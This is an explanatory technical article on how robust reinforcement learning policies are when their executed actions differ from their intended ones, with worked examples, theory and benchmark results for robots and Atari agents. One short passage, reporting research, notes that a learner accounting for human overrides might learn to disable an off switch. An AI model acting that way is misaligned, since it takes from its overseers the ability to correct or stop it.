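# Robustness of learned AI policies to perturbations of their own actions

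## What does it mean to perturb a policy's own actions?

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do in each situation. The agent may be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model that operates software, and developers now often get the rule by training a neural network instead of writing it by hand. The action that takes effect, called the executed action, often differs from the intended action, which is the one the policy chose, although the usual theory assumes they are the same. For example, a motor slips, a command arrives late, an intruder alters a signal in transit, or a program that picks partly at random selects an option it rates as poor. Robustness to action perturbations is the degree to which a policy keeps performing well when the executed and intended actions differ.

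### States, actions and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, divides one run at a task (an episode) into steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its parts are:

- State, sₜ ∈ S: the situation at step t, in enough detail that the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future.
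- Action, aₜ ∈ A: the option the agent picks at that step.
- Policy, aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ): the probability of each action in each state.
- Dynamics, sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ): the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- Reward, rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ): the number the step earns. A cost is a negative reward.
- Return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …: the total over the episode. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less; γ = 1 leaves them at full weight.
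- Markov decision process, M = (S, A, P, r, γ): all of the above except the policy, which is the thing to be found.

Much of what follows uses Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy π from then on: Q(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then π]. Q for the intended action minus Q for the executed one is the expected loss in return from a single wrong action, provided that all later actions are executed as the policy chooses.

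### Where the change enters

Disruptions can occur at several points in the loop between an agent and its environment. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks, includes a possible disruption at each point. When the environment is in state sₜ, the agent receives a possibly distorted version of that state and picks an action aₜ. Something may then turn aₜ into a different action ãₜ. The environment responds to ãₜ, under dynamics that may differ from those in training. The reward signal can also be wrong. Disruptions can also occur inside the agent, where a change to the network's weights or internal activations (a policy perturbation) alters how it chooses actions.

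| What changes | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action | Noise shifts the gripper's target before the arm moves | The surrounding software runs a different tool call from the one the model wrote |
| Observation | A dirty lens blurs the camera image | The model receives a page as it stood two actions ago |
| Dynamics | The floor is more slippery than in training | After an update, the same click opens a different page |
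| Reward | A faulty sensor credits a failed grasp | An automatic grader passes a wrong answer |
| Network weights | Engineers round the weights to fit a small chip | An operator runs the model at lower numerical precision |

Two recent experiments illustrate the difference between the first two rows. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, perturbs all three position coordinates of each action during the first 150 steps, after the policy produces the action and before the simulated arm carries it out. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues leave a simulated household unchanged but show the language model an out-of-date description of it. The model may choose poorly as a result, but every executed action is one it chose.

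The distinction between perturbed actions and changed dynamics is much less sharp. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for testing robust learning methods, classifies a motor running at 80% of its normal gear strength as changed dynamics, while *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) counts limited motor power and motor failure as uncertainty about actions. *MAVRL* (2026) uses small grid worlds with cliffs and traps in which a random action replaces the chosen one at a set rate, and describes this as a perturbation of the dynamics. Both descriptions are legitimate, because if action b replaces action a with probability α, one can treat the replacement as part of the environment, with new dynamics (1−α)P(· | s, a) + αP(· | s, b), and no measurement of states and intended actions can distinguish the two. Describing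 the perturbation as a change of action does add a limit on the damage, since a replaced action can only do what some available action could have done, such as pushing a robot off a ledge but not doubling its weight.

Changing a policy's weights raises the question of which action counts as "intended". *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) treats errors from compressing a network as another way for the executed action to depart from the policy. On this view, the intended action is the one the original network would choose, and the compressed network executes it imperfectly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) puts such changes in a separate category, "policy implementation", which none of the studies it selected for comparison had tested. A separate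 category seems better, because rounding the weights can change the choice in many states at once, and in the same way on every visit, whereas a gust of wind disturbs one action and leaves the policy unchanged.

These distinctions matter when reading the literature because "robust" in a paper's title often refers to something other than actions. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that most robust reinforcement learning methods dealt with misperceived states, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same emphasis.

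### The forms a perturbation can take

Replacement, the simplest form of perturbation, swaps the intended action for another with probability α. It suits agents that choose from a discrete set of actions, such as moves in a game or tools in a list, where "slightly different" has no obvious meaning.

When actions are numbers, such as motor torques, a perturbation can instead add a disturbance, giving ãₜ = aₜ + δₜ, where ε is the largest allowed size of δₜ. Gaussian noise has no largest size, so experimenters state its standard deviation. A variant mixes the intended action aₜ with another action bₜ in fixed proportion, giving (1−α)aₜ + αbₜ. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) compares replacement to a sudden push and the mixture to a constant interfering force, such as the drag of a robot that is heavier than expected.

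Small implementation choices can determine whether added noise has any effect. For example, if a controller commands a torque of 1.5 from a motor whose limit is 1.0, subtracting 0.2 before the limit applies leaves the delivered torque at 1.0, while subtracting it afterwards reduces the torque to 0.8. Chen and colleagues include tests of both kinds.

The remaining forms concern timing. In repetition, the previous command runs again or stays in force too long, and the new one may be lost. In delay, every command runs late, so a lag of one step gives ãₜ = aₜ₋₁. One step is 8 milliseconds in Chen and colleagues' test on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. In omission, the command has no effect and the environment falls back on some default, which needs to be specified because an arm that holds its position fails very differently from one that goes limp. With language-model agents, a tool call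 can time out without running, or software can retry a call that had already succeeded. The retry is harmless if the call reads a file, but it can send a payment twice. Chen and colleagues class timing faults separately, as latency, but these faults also make the executed action differ from the one the policy has just chosen.

Any of these perturbations can be random or adversarial. An adversary is a process that picks perturbations to minimize the return, and researchers often use one to estimate a policy's worst-case return. Authors also use the word loosely. Several of the "adversarial" action tests in Chen and colleagues' library follow a fixed rule, such as subtracting part of the policy's chosen action. Such a rule may lower the return a lot without being the worst possible, so a policy's return under it is an upper bound on its worst-case return. Perturbations also differ in frequency.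 Gu and colleagues allow them at every step, once per episode or at intervals.

Finally, the agent may or may not know which action was executed. A robot with joint sensors can compare its commands with how its limbs moved, but without those sensors it can only infer the executed action from the next state.

### Two routes past a drop

Perturbing a policy's actions can change which policy is best. For example, suppose a short route to a goal takes 10 steps along the edge of a drop, and a safe route takes 14. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall adds −100 and ends the episode. If every action goes as intended, the short route's undiscounted return is higher by 4.

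Now let a step over the edge replace each action beside the drop with probability α, and assume that the safe route stays safe. The agent gets to take its first step for certain, its second with probability 1−α, its third with probability (1−α)², and so on. Summing the ten terms gives (1−(1−α)^10)/α expected steps. The chance of falling somewhere along the way is 1−(1−α)^10. The short route's expected cost is therefore

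(1−(1−α)^10)/α + 100(1−(1−α)^10).

| α | Chance of a fall | Expected steps | Expected cost, short route | Cost, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.96 | 10.95 | 14 |
| 0.0043 | 4.2% | 9.81 | about 14 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 9.56 | 19.1 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 8.03 | 48.2 | 14 |

The ranking flips near α = 0.0043, or about one action in 230. Above that level, the best policy without noise is no longer the best policy. More training in a noise-free simulator would not help, because the short route is optimal there. At α = 0.01, noise causes an increase from 10 to 19.1. The first part, from 10 to 14, is unavoidable because no policy can do better than the safe route. The rest comes from keeping a policy suited to a world without noise.

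Such a small α matters because Q differs greatly between the two actions. On the first step beside the drop, walking on is worth −10 and stepping off is worth −101, if nothing else goes wrong. This gap of 91 grows to 100 by the tenth step. The ten gaps add up to 955, so a small α lowers the expected return by roughly 955α. A perturbation's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows the size of these gaps.

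The numbers also depend on how the replacement action is chosen. If it were a random move in one of four directions, only one of them over the edge, the break-even α would be nearly four times as high, at roughly 0.017. An adversary allowed one replacement per episode would wait for the tenth step and reduce the agent's return by 110 every time. If fatal replacements instead occurred at random with α = 0.1, which also averages one per ten steps, they would reduce the return by 71.6 on average.

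It also matters whether the agent learns which action was executed. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates Q from experience on the assumption that the best action will follow at every later step. If its record lists executed actions, each fall lowers the estimate for "step over the edge", an action the agent never means to choose, and the estimate for walking on stays at −10. The agent therefore keeps to the short route however often it falls. Langlois and Everitt prove the general result that a policy satisfying the condition Q-learning is designed to satisfy is optimal for the environment *without* the modifications. If the record lists only intended actions, each fall is attributed to "walk on", the estimate for walking on drops towards −19.1 at α = 0.01, and the agent learns to take the safe route.

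The first outcome is not necessarily a defect. Langlois and Everitt consider a human supervisor who overrides dangerous actions. A learner that takes these overrides into account might learn to avoid being overridden, for instance by disabling an off switch. But they also point out that a learner that ignores modifications will not avoid damaging itself.

### When the action stays in the context

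When a language model acts, its action becomes part of the text it continues from. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training such models by reinforcement learning, sets out the usual formulation, in which the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) produced so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the state. If a perturbation replaces one token with another, the substitute is part of every later state in that response. The paper also gives an alternative in which a whole response counts as one action and the episode then ends, so there is no later decision to disturb. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on whether an action is a token or a whole response.

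Agents that use tools add another stage. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024), the model writes a phrase, software maps it to a command, and the command runs. The executed action can differ from the intended one because of either the mapping or the run itself. The transcript then typically holds both the call and its result, which the model reads before choosing its next action. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, accordingly defines the policy over the whole history of observations and actions, not just the current screen.

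A wrong action can thus do harm in two ways. It can damage the environment, and Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies a directory and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. It can also remain in the context and affect later actions. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) isolates this second effect by inserting a mistaken call and its result into some training transcripts. In one transcript, the inserted call looks up a product using a customer's ID number. The correct next call, fetching that customer's order, is the same with or without the insertion, so if a model does worse at that step, the cause is the inserted text rather than any damage to the task.

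If a robot controller reads only the current state, a perturbation can affect its later actions only through that state. If someone pushes the arm aside and it returns to exactly where it was, the controller's action probabilities are the same as before the push. A language-model agent also reads its transcript, which still contains the mistake after every spoiled file has been restored, unless someone removes it. A controller with memory is closer to the language model in this respect.

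This also complicates what the agent sees. When software runs a different call from the one the model wrote, the transcript can show the written call followed by a result that doesn't fit it, or it can show the executed call, so that the model reads an action it didn't choose as if it were its own.

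## How is robustness to perturbed actions defined mathematically?

To define robustness, one has to state which perturbations a policy may face and how to score it when it faces them. If a designer knows the distribution of the perturbations, the ordinary theory is enough, because one can treat them as part of the dynamics. The harder case is the one where the designer knows only a limit on the perturbations. The usual approach is then to score a policy by its worst-case return, which Xu and colleagues express in a general form:

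max over π, min over ν, of E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, ãₜ)]

Here ν is the adversary, which turns aₜ into ãₜ. The order of the two operations means that the designer commits to a policy first, and the adversary then chooses the most damaging perturbations for that policy. Most of the theory uses one of three models of what ν can do.

### Replacing the action with probability α

In the probabilistic model of Tessler and colleagues, the agent draws an action a from π(· | s) and the adversary draws an action b from its own policy ν(· | s). The environment executes a with probability 1−α and b with probability α, so the executed action follows the mixture

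(1−α)π(· | s) + αν(· | s).

The objective is the max-min above, with every action drawn from this mixture. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic model always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it picks the same action every time it is in a given state. In many other zero-sum games, good play is random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

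The reason is visible in the equation for the best achievable worst-case return. Let V\*(s) be that return starting from state s. Let Q\*(s, a) be the same quantity when a is the action *executed* in s and perturbations resume at the next step. Then

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V\*(s′)]

V\*(s) = (1−α) maxₐ Q\*(s, a) + α min_b Q\*(s, b).

The agent's action a and the adversary's action b appear in separate terms. Randomizing doesn't help the agent, because it turns the first term into an average of Q-values, which can't exceed the largest of them. The adversary's best choice of b doesn't depend on a, because a has no effect whenever b replaces it, so the adversary would gain nothing from seeing which action the agent drew. Because the terms are separate, it also makes no difference which side commits first, so the max-min equals the min-max.

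In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest robust Q-value, and α does not directly affect that comparison (unless α = 1, when the agent controls nothing). α changes the policy only by changing the values of later states. The two routes past a drop show how this works. Tessler and colleagues allow α to vary by state, so we can set it to 0.01 beside the drop and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. In the last of the ten cells, walking on is worth −1 and stepping off is worth −101, which gives V\* = 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−101) = −2, compared with −1 without an adversary. One cell earlier, V\* is −3.98 instead of −2, and at the first cell it is −19.1 instead of −10. Walking on still beats stepping off by a wide margin in all ten cells, so the agent's choice there stays the same. Its choice changes at the fork, where the safe route is now better.

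Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, derive the same equations for episodes of a fixed length. They also note that the mixture is always within α of π in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. However, only when π is deterministic can every distribution within that distance be written as such a mixture. If π gives two actions probability 0.5 each and α = 0.1, the mixture can lower the probability of one action only to 0.45, while a distribution at distance 0.1 can lower it to 0.4.

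### Blending the action with an adversary's

In the noisy model of Tessler and colleagues, the adversary supplies the second action in the mixture:

ã = (1−α)a + αb.

The objective is again the max-min return, now with these blended actions. Blending requires that the average of two permitted actions also be permitted, as it is for motor torques within fixed limits.

The Q-value now depends on a mixture of the agent's and adversary's actions, Q(s, (1−α)a + αb), and this can make a random policy strictly better than any deterministic one. Suppose there is one state, actions lie between −1 and 1, and executing x earns a reward of |x|, so larger actions in either direction earn more. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the executed action is (1−α) − α = 1−2α. By symmetry, always choosing −1 guarantees the same reward, and actions closer to 0 guarantee less. At α = 0.1,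 the most a deterministic policy can guarantee is therefore 0.8.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability. Whatever b the adversary picks, it reduces the size of the push in one case and increases it by the same amount in the other. The expected reward is

½|(1−α) + αb| + ½|−(1−α) + αb| = 1−α

for every b, as long as α is at most 0.5. The guarantee rises from 0.8 to 0.9. No policy can do better, because an adversary that always plays 0 leaves an executed action of (1−α)a, whose size is at most 1−α. Tessler and colleagues prove their general result with the reward x² instead of |x|, which gives guarantees of 0.64 and 0.81 at the same α.

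This gain requires the adversary, which knows the policy and its equal odds, to pick b before it sees the result of the draw. If it could see the draw first, it would oppose every push and the guarantee would fall back to 0.8. Whether a random policy helps against a real intruder therefore depends on whether the intruder can read a command before altering it. The order of commitment also matters for deterministic players. If the adversary had to fix b first, the agent could push in the same direction and earn at least 0.9.

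Under the probabilistic model with the same reward, always choosing 1 already guarantees 0.9, because the worst the adversary can do is substitute 0 one time in ten. The benefit of randomizing also depends on the shape of the reward. In the noisy model, randomizing doesn't help if the Q-value is concave in the executed action, as with a reward of −x², because the mean of a random action then does at least as well against every b. Many control tasks penalize deviations from a target in roughly this way. Randomizing is more likely to help when a bad action lies between two good ones, as when steering left or right around an obstacle.

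### Adding a bounded disturbance

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* defines a third model, in which the adversary chooses the added disturbance:

ã = a + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the components of δ, so under the bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, an adversary acting on a robot with eight motors can shift all eight commands by ε at once. The adversary draws δ from a policy ν(s) that depends on the state but not on the action the agent samples. The objective is the max-min return under this bound.

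The additive and noisy models limit perturbations differently. In the noisy model, the executed action is a + α(b − a), so the largest possible shift depends on the commanded action a. With actions between −1 and 1, that shift is 2α when the agent commands either extreme and α when it commands 0, and the executed action always stays within the motor's limits. The additive model allows the same shift for every command, so the result can exceed those limits unless the environment clips it.

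| Commanded action | Probabilistic, α = 0.1 | Noisy, α = 0.1 | Additive, ε = 0.2, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise anything from −1 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 with probability 0.9, otherwise anything from −1 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 with probability 0.9, otherwise anything from −1 to 1 | −0.55 to −0.35 | −0.7 to −0.3 |

A policy that is robust at α = 0.1 in one model may not be robust at the same α in another. The probabilistic adversary can fully reverse a command, but only occasionally, whereas the noisy and additive adversaries interfere at every step but cannot reverse a strong command.

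Random policies can help in the additive model too. With the reward |x| and ε = 0.2, always choosing 1 guarantees a reward of 0.8. Choosing 1 or −1 with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 1, or 0.9 if the environment clips actions to the range from −1 to 1.

For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the disturbances δ, its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, and the agent's policy is part of the adversary's environment. The agent's return against the trained adversary is an estimate of the worst-case return, which is too high if the adversary was poorly trained.

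### Which changes in the environment the probabilistic model covers

Research on robustness to actions borrows much of its theory from the robust Markov decision process, an older model in which the dynamics and rewards themselves are uncertain. The designer specifies an uncertainty set F of possible environments and looks for the policy with the best return in the worst of them:

max over π, min over (P̃, r̃) ∈ F, of E[Σₜ γᵗ r̃(sₜ, aₜ)].

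Xu and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard for an arbitrary set F, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It becomes manageable if F is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in any other. If the worst cases are also independent for each action within a state, a deterministic optimal policy exists. If they are independent only between states, so one choice affects all the actions available in a state, the optimal policy may have to be random.

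Tessler and colleagues show that the probabilistic model is a special case. Its uncertainty set contains every environment of the form

P̃(· | s, a) = (1−α)P(· | s, a) + α Σ_b ν(b | s)P(· | s, b)

r̃(s, a) = (1−α)r(s, a) + α Σ_b ν(b | s)r(s, b),

one for each adversarial policy ν. The same ν has to appear in both lines, since otherwise the worst case could combine the reward of one action with the consequences of another. The adversary's choice in a state affects all the agent's actions there, which in general might call for a random policy. But it adds the same amount to the value of each action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The noisy model also has one b for all the agent's actions in a state, but the effect of b there differs from action to action, which is why randomizing can help.

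This formula also shows which environments the set leaves out. Suppose a robot in a corridor can move one cell left or one cell right, and normally each command works. At α = 0.1, the set includes a corridor in which "right" moves the robot left up to 10% of the time. It doesn't include:

- a slippery corridor where "right" sometimes carries the robot two cells, because no available action does that;
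- a sticky wheel that sometimes leaves the robot where it was, unless "wait" is also an available action;
- a wiring fault that swaps left and right, because at least 90% of the original dynamics must remain;
- a heavier robot that travels nine tenths of a cell on every command, which breaks both conditions.

The set is too large in another respect. It lets the adversary choose a different harmful action in each state, whereas a real fault often has a single cause that acts the same way everywhere, such as one unknown friction coefficient for the whole floor. The worst case may therefore combine failures that no single cause would produce, and the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary. Xu and colleagues describe other uncertainty sets that link the errors in different states to reduce this excess caution.

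Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every kind of worst case, but it requires the designer to supply only the number α rather than a set of possible environments. Their comparison between the noisy model and a heavier robot is intuitive and unproven, so experiments are needed to test whether training on these models helps when the robot's mass changes.

### Computing a robust policy when the environment is known

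Policy iteration is a standard method for finding the best policy in a known Markov decision process by alternately evaluating a policy and improving it. Tessler and colleagues adapt it to the probabilistic model by alternating between the two players:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and compute the agent's best response. The adversary is then just part of the environment, so any method for ordinary Markov decision processes will do.
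2. In each state, switch the adversary to the action b with the lowest r(s, b) + γE[V(s′)], where V is the value of the current pair of policies.

In the two-route example with α = 0.01, suppose the algorithm starts with a harmless adversary that always walks on. The agent's best response is the short route, at a cost of 10. The adversary then switches to stepping off in every cell beside the drop. This raises the cost of the short route to 19.1, so the agent changes to the safe route, at a cost of 14. The next update leaves the adversary unchanged, and the algorithm stops.

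A "soft" version moves the adversary's policy only a fraction η of the way towards its new choice in each round. Tessler and colleagues prove that every round reduces the error, measured as the largest gap between the current value and V\* in any state, at least by the factor

1 − η + γη.

With η = 1 this is γ. For γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after 459 rounds at η = 1 and after 4,603 rounds at η = 0.1. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to tolerate estimation errors better, but they leave the analysis for later work and warn that a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the agent. After five updates in the two-route example with η = 0.1, the adversary steps off 41% of the time it has control. The short route then costs 13.8, and the agent stays on it. After the sixth update, the adversary steps off 47% of the time, the cost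 rises to 14.4, and the agent abandons the short route altogether.

Each round takes more work in the noisy model because the adversary's best action depends on the agent's. Step 2 therefore requires solving a small game in every state, and in the solution both players may choose their actions at random. Tessler and colleagues say that with this harder step the error again shrinks by the factor γ. But their deep-learning method uses the easier update for both models, so it would lack a guarantee for the noisy model even with exact calculations.

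For the additive model, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* avoids a separate adversary by putting the worst disturbance into the equation that evaluates the policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[Q(s′, a′ + δ)] ],

where the agent draws a′ from π(· | s′). Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any starting guess shrinks the error by at least the factor γ each time, and the result is the policy's return against its worst adversary. The minimum takes later consequences into account, so the adversary will accept a small loss now to cause a larger one later. To improve the policy, the method then picks, in each state, the distribution over actions with the best worst-case Q-value. The paper proves that this never lowers the policy's worst-case return in any state, and that repeating the two steps leads to an optimal policy.

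The published proof of optimality has a gap because it swaps the maximum over actions with the minimum over disturbances without stating when this is valid. For example, with a reward of −x² and ε = 0.2, an agent that chooses first can guarantee only −0.04, but one that chooses after the disturbance can cancel it and get 0. The conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the swap, though. If another round of improvement can't raise the policy's value in any state, that value already satisfies the max-then-min equation that defines the optimum, at least among the kinds of policy the method searches.

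### How much experience a learner needs

These algorithms assume that the dynamics are known. Liu and colleagues ask how many episodes a learner needs if it has to discover them. They use the probabilistic model with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every robust Q-value. At each step, with probability 1−α it executes the action with the highest upper estimate, and with probability α it executes the action with the lowest lower estimate. It records the reward and the next state, and after each episode recalculates all the estimates from the last step back to the first.

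The two estimates make the learner explore actions for both the agent and the adversary. An action it has rarely tried has a wide range of possible values, so it looks high-return to the agent and low-return to the adversary, and one of them will soon select it. The estimates also give each policy a certificate, an interval that contains the policy's true worst-case return with high probability. The algorithm outputs the policy with the narrowest interval.

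Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the returned policy falls short of the best worst-case return by at most Δ after a number of episodes of the order of

SAH³/Δ² + S²AH³/Δ,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Once Δ is small enough for the first term to dominate, halving Δ requires four times as many episodes, and doubling the length of an episode requires eight times as many. They also bound the regret, which is the total shortfall in worst-case return of all the policies tried over K episodes. It is of the order of √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, so the average shortfall per episode eventually falls in proportion to 1/√K.

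The leading terms match known lower bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case α = 0, so no algorithm can improve on these rates for all values of α. The rates may not be the best possible at each particular α, and they aren't at α = 1, where there is nothing to learn because every policy has the same worst-case return.

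This efficiency is possible because only one action takes effect at each step in the probabilistic model, and what the learner finds out about it is useful to both players. In a general zero-sum game, the outcome of a step can depend on both players' moves, so a learner may have to try every combination. Algorithms designed for such games can also be used here, but Liu and colleagues calculate that the bounds for two leading ones are larger by a factor of A or H². They also give a simpler algorithm that doesn't estimate the dynamics, but the leading term of its bound grows with H⁵, so doubling the length of an episode requires 32 times as many episodes.

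### What the guarantees assume

All these results apply to a stated α or ε. If a robot's commands are perturbed more often or by more than the designer assumed, the theorems give no guarantee about its return. The theorems also assume conditions that a neural network doesn't meet.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What changes with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence in the probabilistic model (Tessler and colleagues) | Finitely many states, known dynamics, rewards and dynamics that vary continuously with the action, an exact best response in every round | A few gradient steps replace the best response, and the values are approximate |
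| Convergence in the additive model (*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*) | Exact values, the true worst disturbance in every state, a constant ε | A gradient search may miss the worst disturbance |
| Regret and number of episodes (Liu and colleagues) | A table of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, a known α, the ability to execute the adversary's actions during training | The learner meets few states twice, so it can't keep separate counts for each |

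The convergence proofs rely on updating each state's value separately. In a network, the same weights determine the values of many states, so correcting one state's value shifts others. An exact update always reduces the largest error, but if the network then fits the updated values imperfectly, that error may increase instead. Tessler and colleagues say that convergence can't be guaranteed in this setting and that their deep-learning method should be treated as a heuristic.

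If gradient descent stops at a disturbance that is bad but not the worst, training overestimates the policy's worst-case return and may favor actions whose weaknesses the search missed. Restricting the type of policy can also make the optimum unreachable. Tessler and colleagues train networks that output a single action for each state. These networks can still represent an optimal policy in the probabilistic model, but the noisy model sometimes requires a random policy, which they cannot represent.

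The bounds of Liu and colleagues are uninformative for a more basic reason: they grow with the number of states, and a robot whose joint angles vary continuously has infinitely many. Dividing each angle into intervals would make the number finite, but ten intervals for each of twelve joints already gives a trillion states, before counting velocities.

Language-model agents fit these definitions even less well. Tool calls such as "open the file" and "send the email" can't be averaged, so the noisy and additive models don't apply to a choice between them. The probabilistic model does apply if the state includes the transcript. But its adversary always picks the worst available call, and an agent with broad permissions usually has at least one disastrous option, such as deleting the user's files. The term α min_b Q\*(s, b) may then depend almost entirely on that call, and be a poor measure of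 how well the agent copes with the milder mistakes it is more likely to make.

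## How much do control policies lose when their actions are perturbed?

The theoretical guarantees don't extend to neural networks, so researchers test how robust a trained controller is. They freeze the policy so that it can't adapt, and run it on a set of tasks with every action executed as intended. They then repeat the tasks with perturbed actions, at several values of α or ε, and calculate the share of unperturbed performance that the policy retains at each value. For example, a robot that completes 90% of its tasks without noise and 60% with noise has retained 67% of its unperturbed performance. Testing at several strengths shows whether performance declines steadily as the perturbation grows or stays nearly level and then drops sharply.

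The loss measured with a frozen policy can include some that further training under the perturbation would avoid. In the two-route example, a frozen policy keeps to the short route, while an agent that learns under the perturbation can switch to the safe one.

### Random noise and trained adversaries

The tester also has to decide how to choose the perturbations. Testing with random noise measures the policy's average performance under that noise, which is the right quantity if real faults resemble it. But it reveals little about rare, damaging sequences. Suppose a robot has eight motors, noise pushes each command up or down by ε with equal odds, and one particular combination of eight pushes makes the robot stumble. An adversary can apply that combination at every step, while random noise produces it about once in 256 steps, and the chance of it occurring ten times in a row is about 10⁻²⁴.

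Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed attacks of this kind, with limits on how much they could change an action and when. They found that trained policies were vulnerable to them. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* later compared random and deliberate perturbations on the same policies. It reports tests of simulated walking robots, with commands scaled to run from −1 to 1 and ε set to 0.15 for the four-legged Ant and 0.2 for the other robots. There were four kinds of perturbation:

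- random values between −ε and ε;
- random choices between the two extremes, −ε and ε;
- the disturbance with the lowest ordinary Q-value, which assumes that no further perturbations will follow;
- the disturbance with the lowest robust Q-value, which assumes that the attack will continue.

The table gives the share of return retained by policies from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no special training for robustness.

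| Simulated robot | Unperturbed return | Random values | Random extremes | Lowest ordinary Q | Lowest robust Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 98% | 84% | 62% | 13% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,953 | 99% | 91% | 49% | 19% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,155 | 68% | 68% | 35% | 20% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 9,745 | 92% | 79% | 61% | 30% |

The last two columns show why an adversary gives only an upper bound on worst-case performance. On Ant, the policy kept 62% of its return against an adversary that used the ordinary Q-value. A better adversary reduced this to 13%, and a still better one might reduce it further, since both rely on approximate Q-values. A policy may therefore survive an attack only because the attack is weak. Putting more effort into the attack helps, but the same paper points out that training an adversary can take more experience than training the original policy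 did.

Random-noise tests and adversarial tests can't replace each other. Under random noise, Hopper looks like the most fragile of the four robots and Ant looks almost immune, yet Ant retains the least performance under the strongest attack. The noise results are more useful for choosing a controller for a machine with worn gears, because wear isn't timed to do the most harm. The adversarial results matter more if an intruder might reach the control signal.

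The retained share is also less meaningful for returns than for success rates. A success rate of zero means the robot always fails, but the zero point of a return depends on how the designer wrote the reward. For example, the average return of policies trained on Ant with PPO, another standard algorithm, fell from 2,964 to −114 under the strongest attack, which gives a retained share of −4%. Adding 1,000 points to every episode would raise this to 22% without changing how the robot moves. Comparisons between policies on the same task are safer than comparisons across tasks.

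### Sticky actions in Atari games

Researchers who work on game-playing agents adopted action perturbations for a different reason, to stop agents from memorizing action sequences. Early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, a research platform that runs Atari 2600 games, were deterministic, so the same button presses always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by replaying a good sequence without looking at the screen.

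Machado and colleagues (2017) proposed "sticky actions" as the remedy in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. At each step, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability ς, which they set to 0.25, and repeats the last action it executed. To show the effect, they compared the Brute with two methods that learn to respond to the screen. The Brute stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried and follows the best one found so far. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The two learning methods were DQN, which trains a neural network by Q-learning, and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, which uses a simpler linear model.

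| Game | The Brute, without → with sticky actions | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, and 96% in Asterix. DQN never lost more than 11%, and its small gains in two games are within the variation between training runs.

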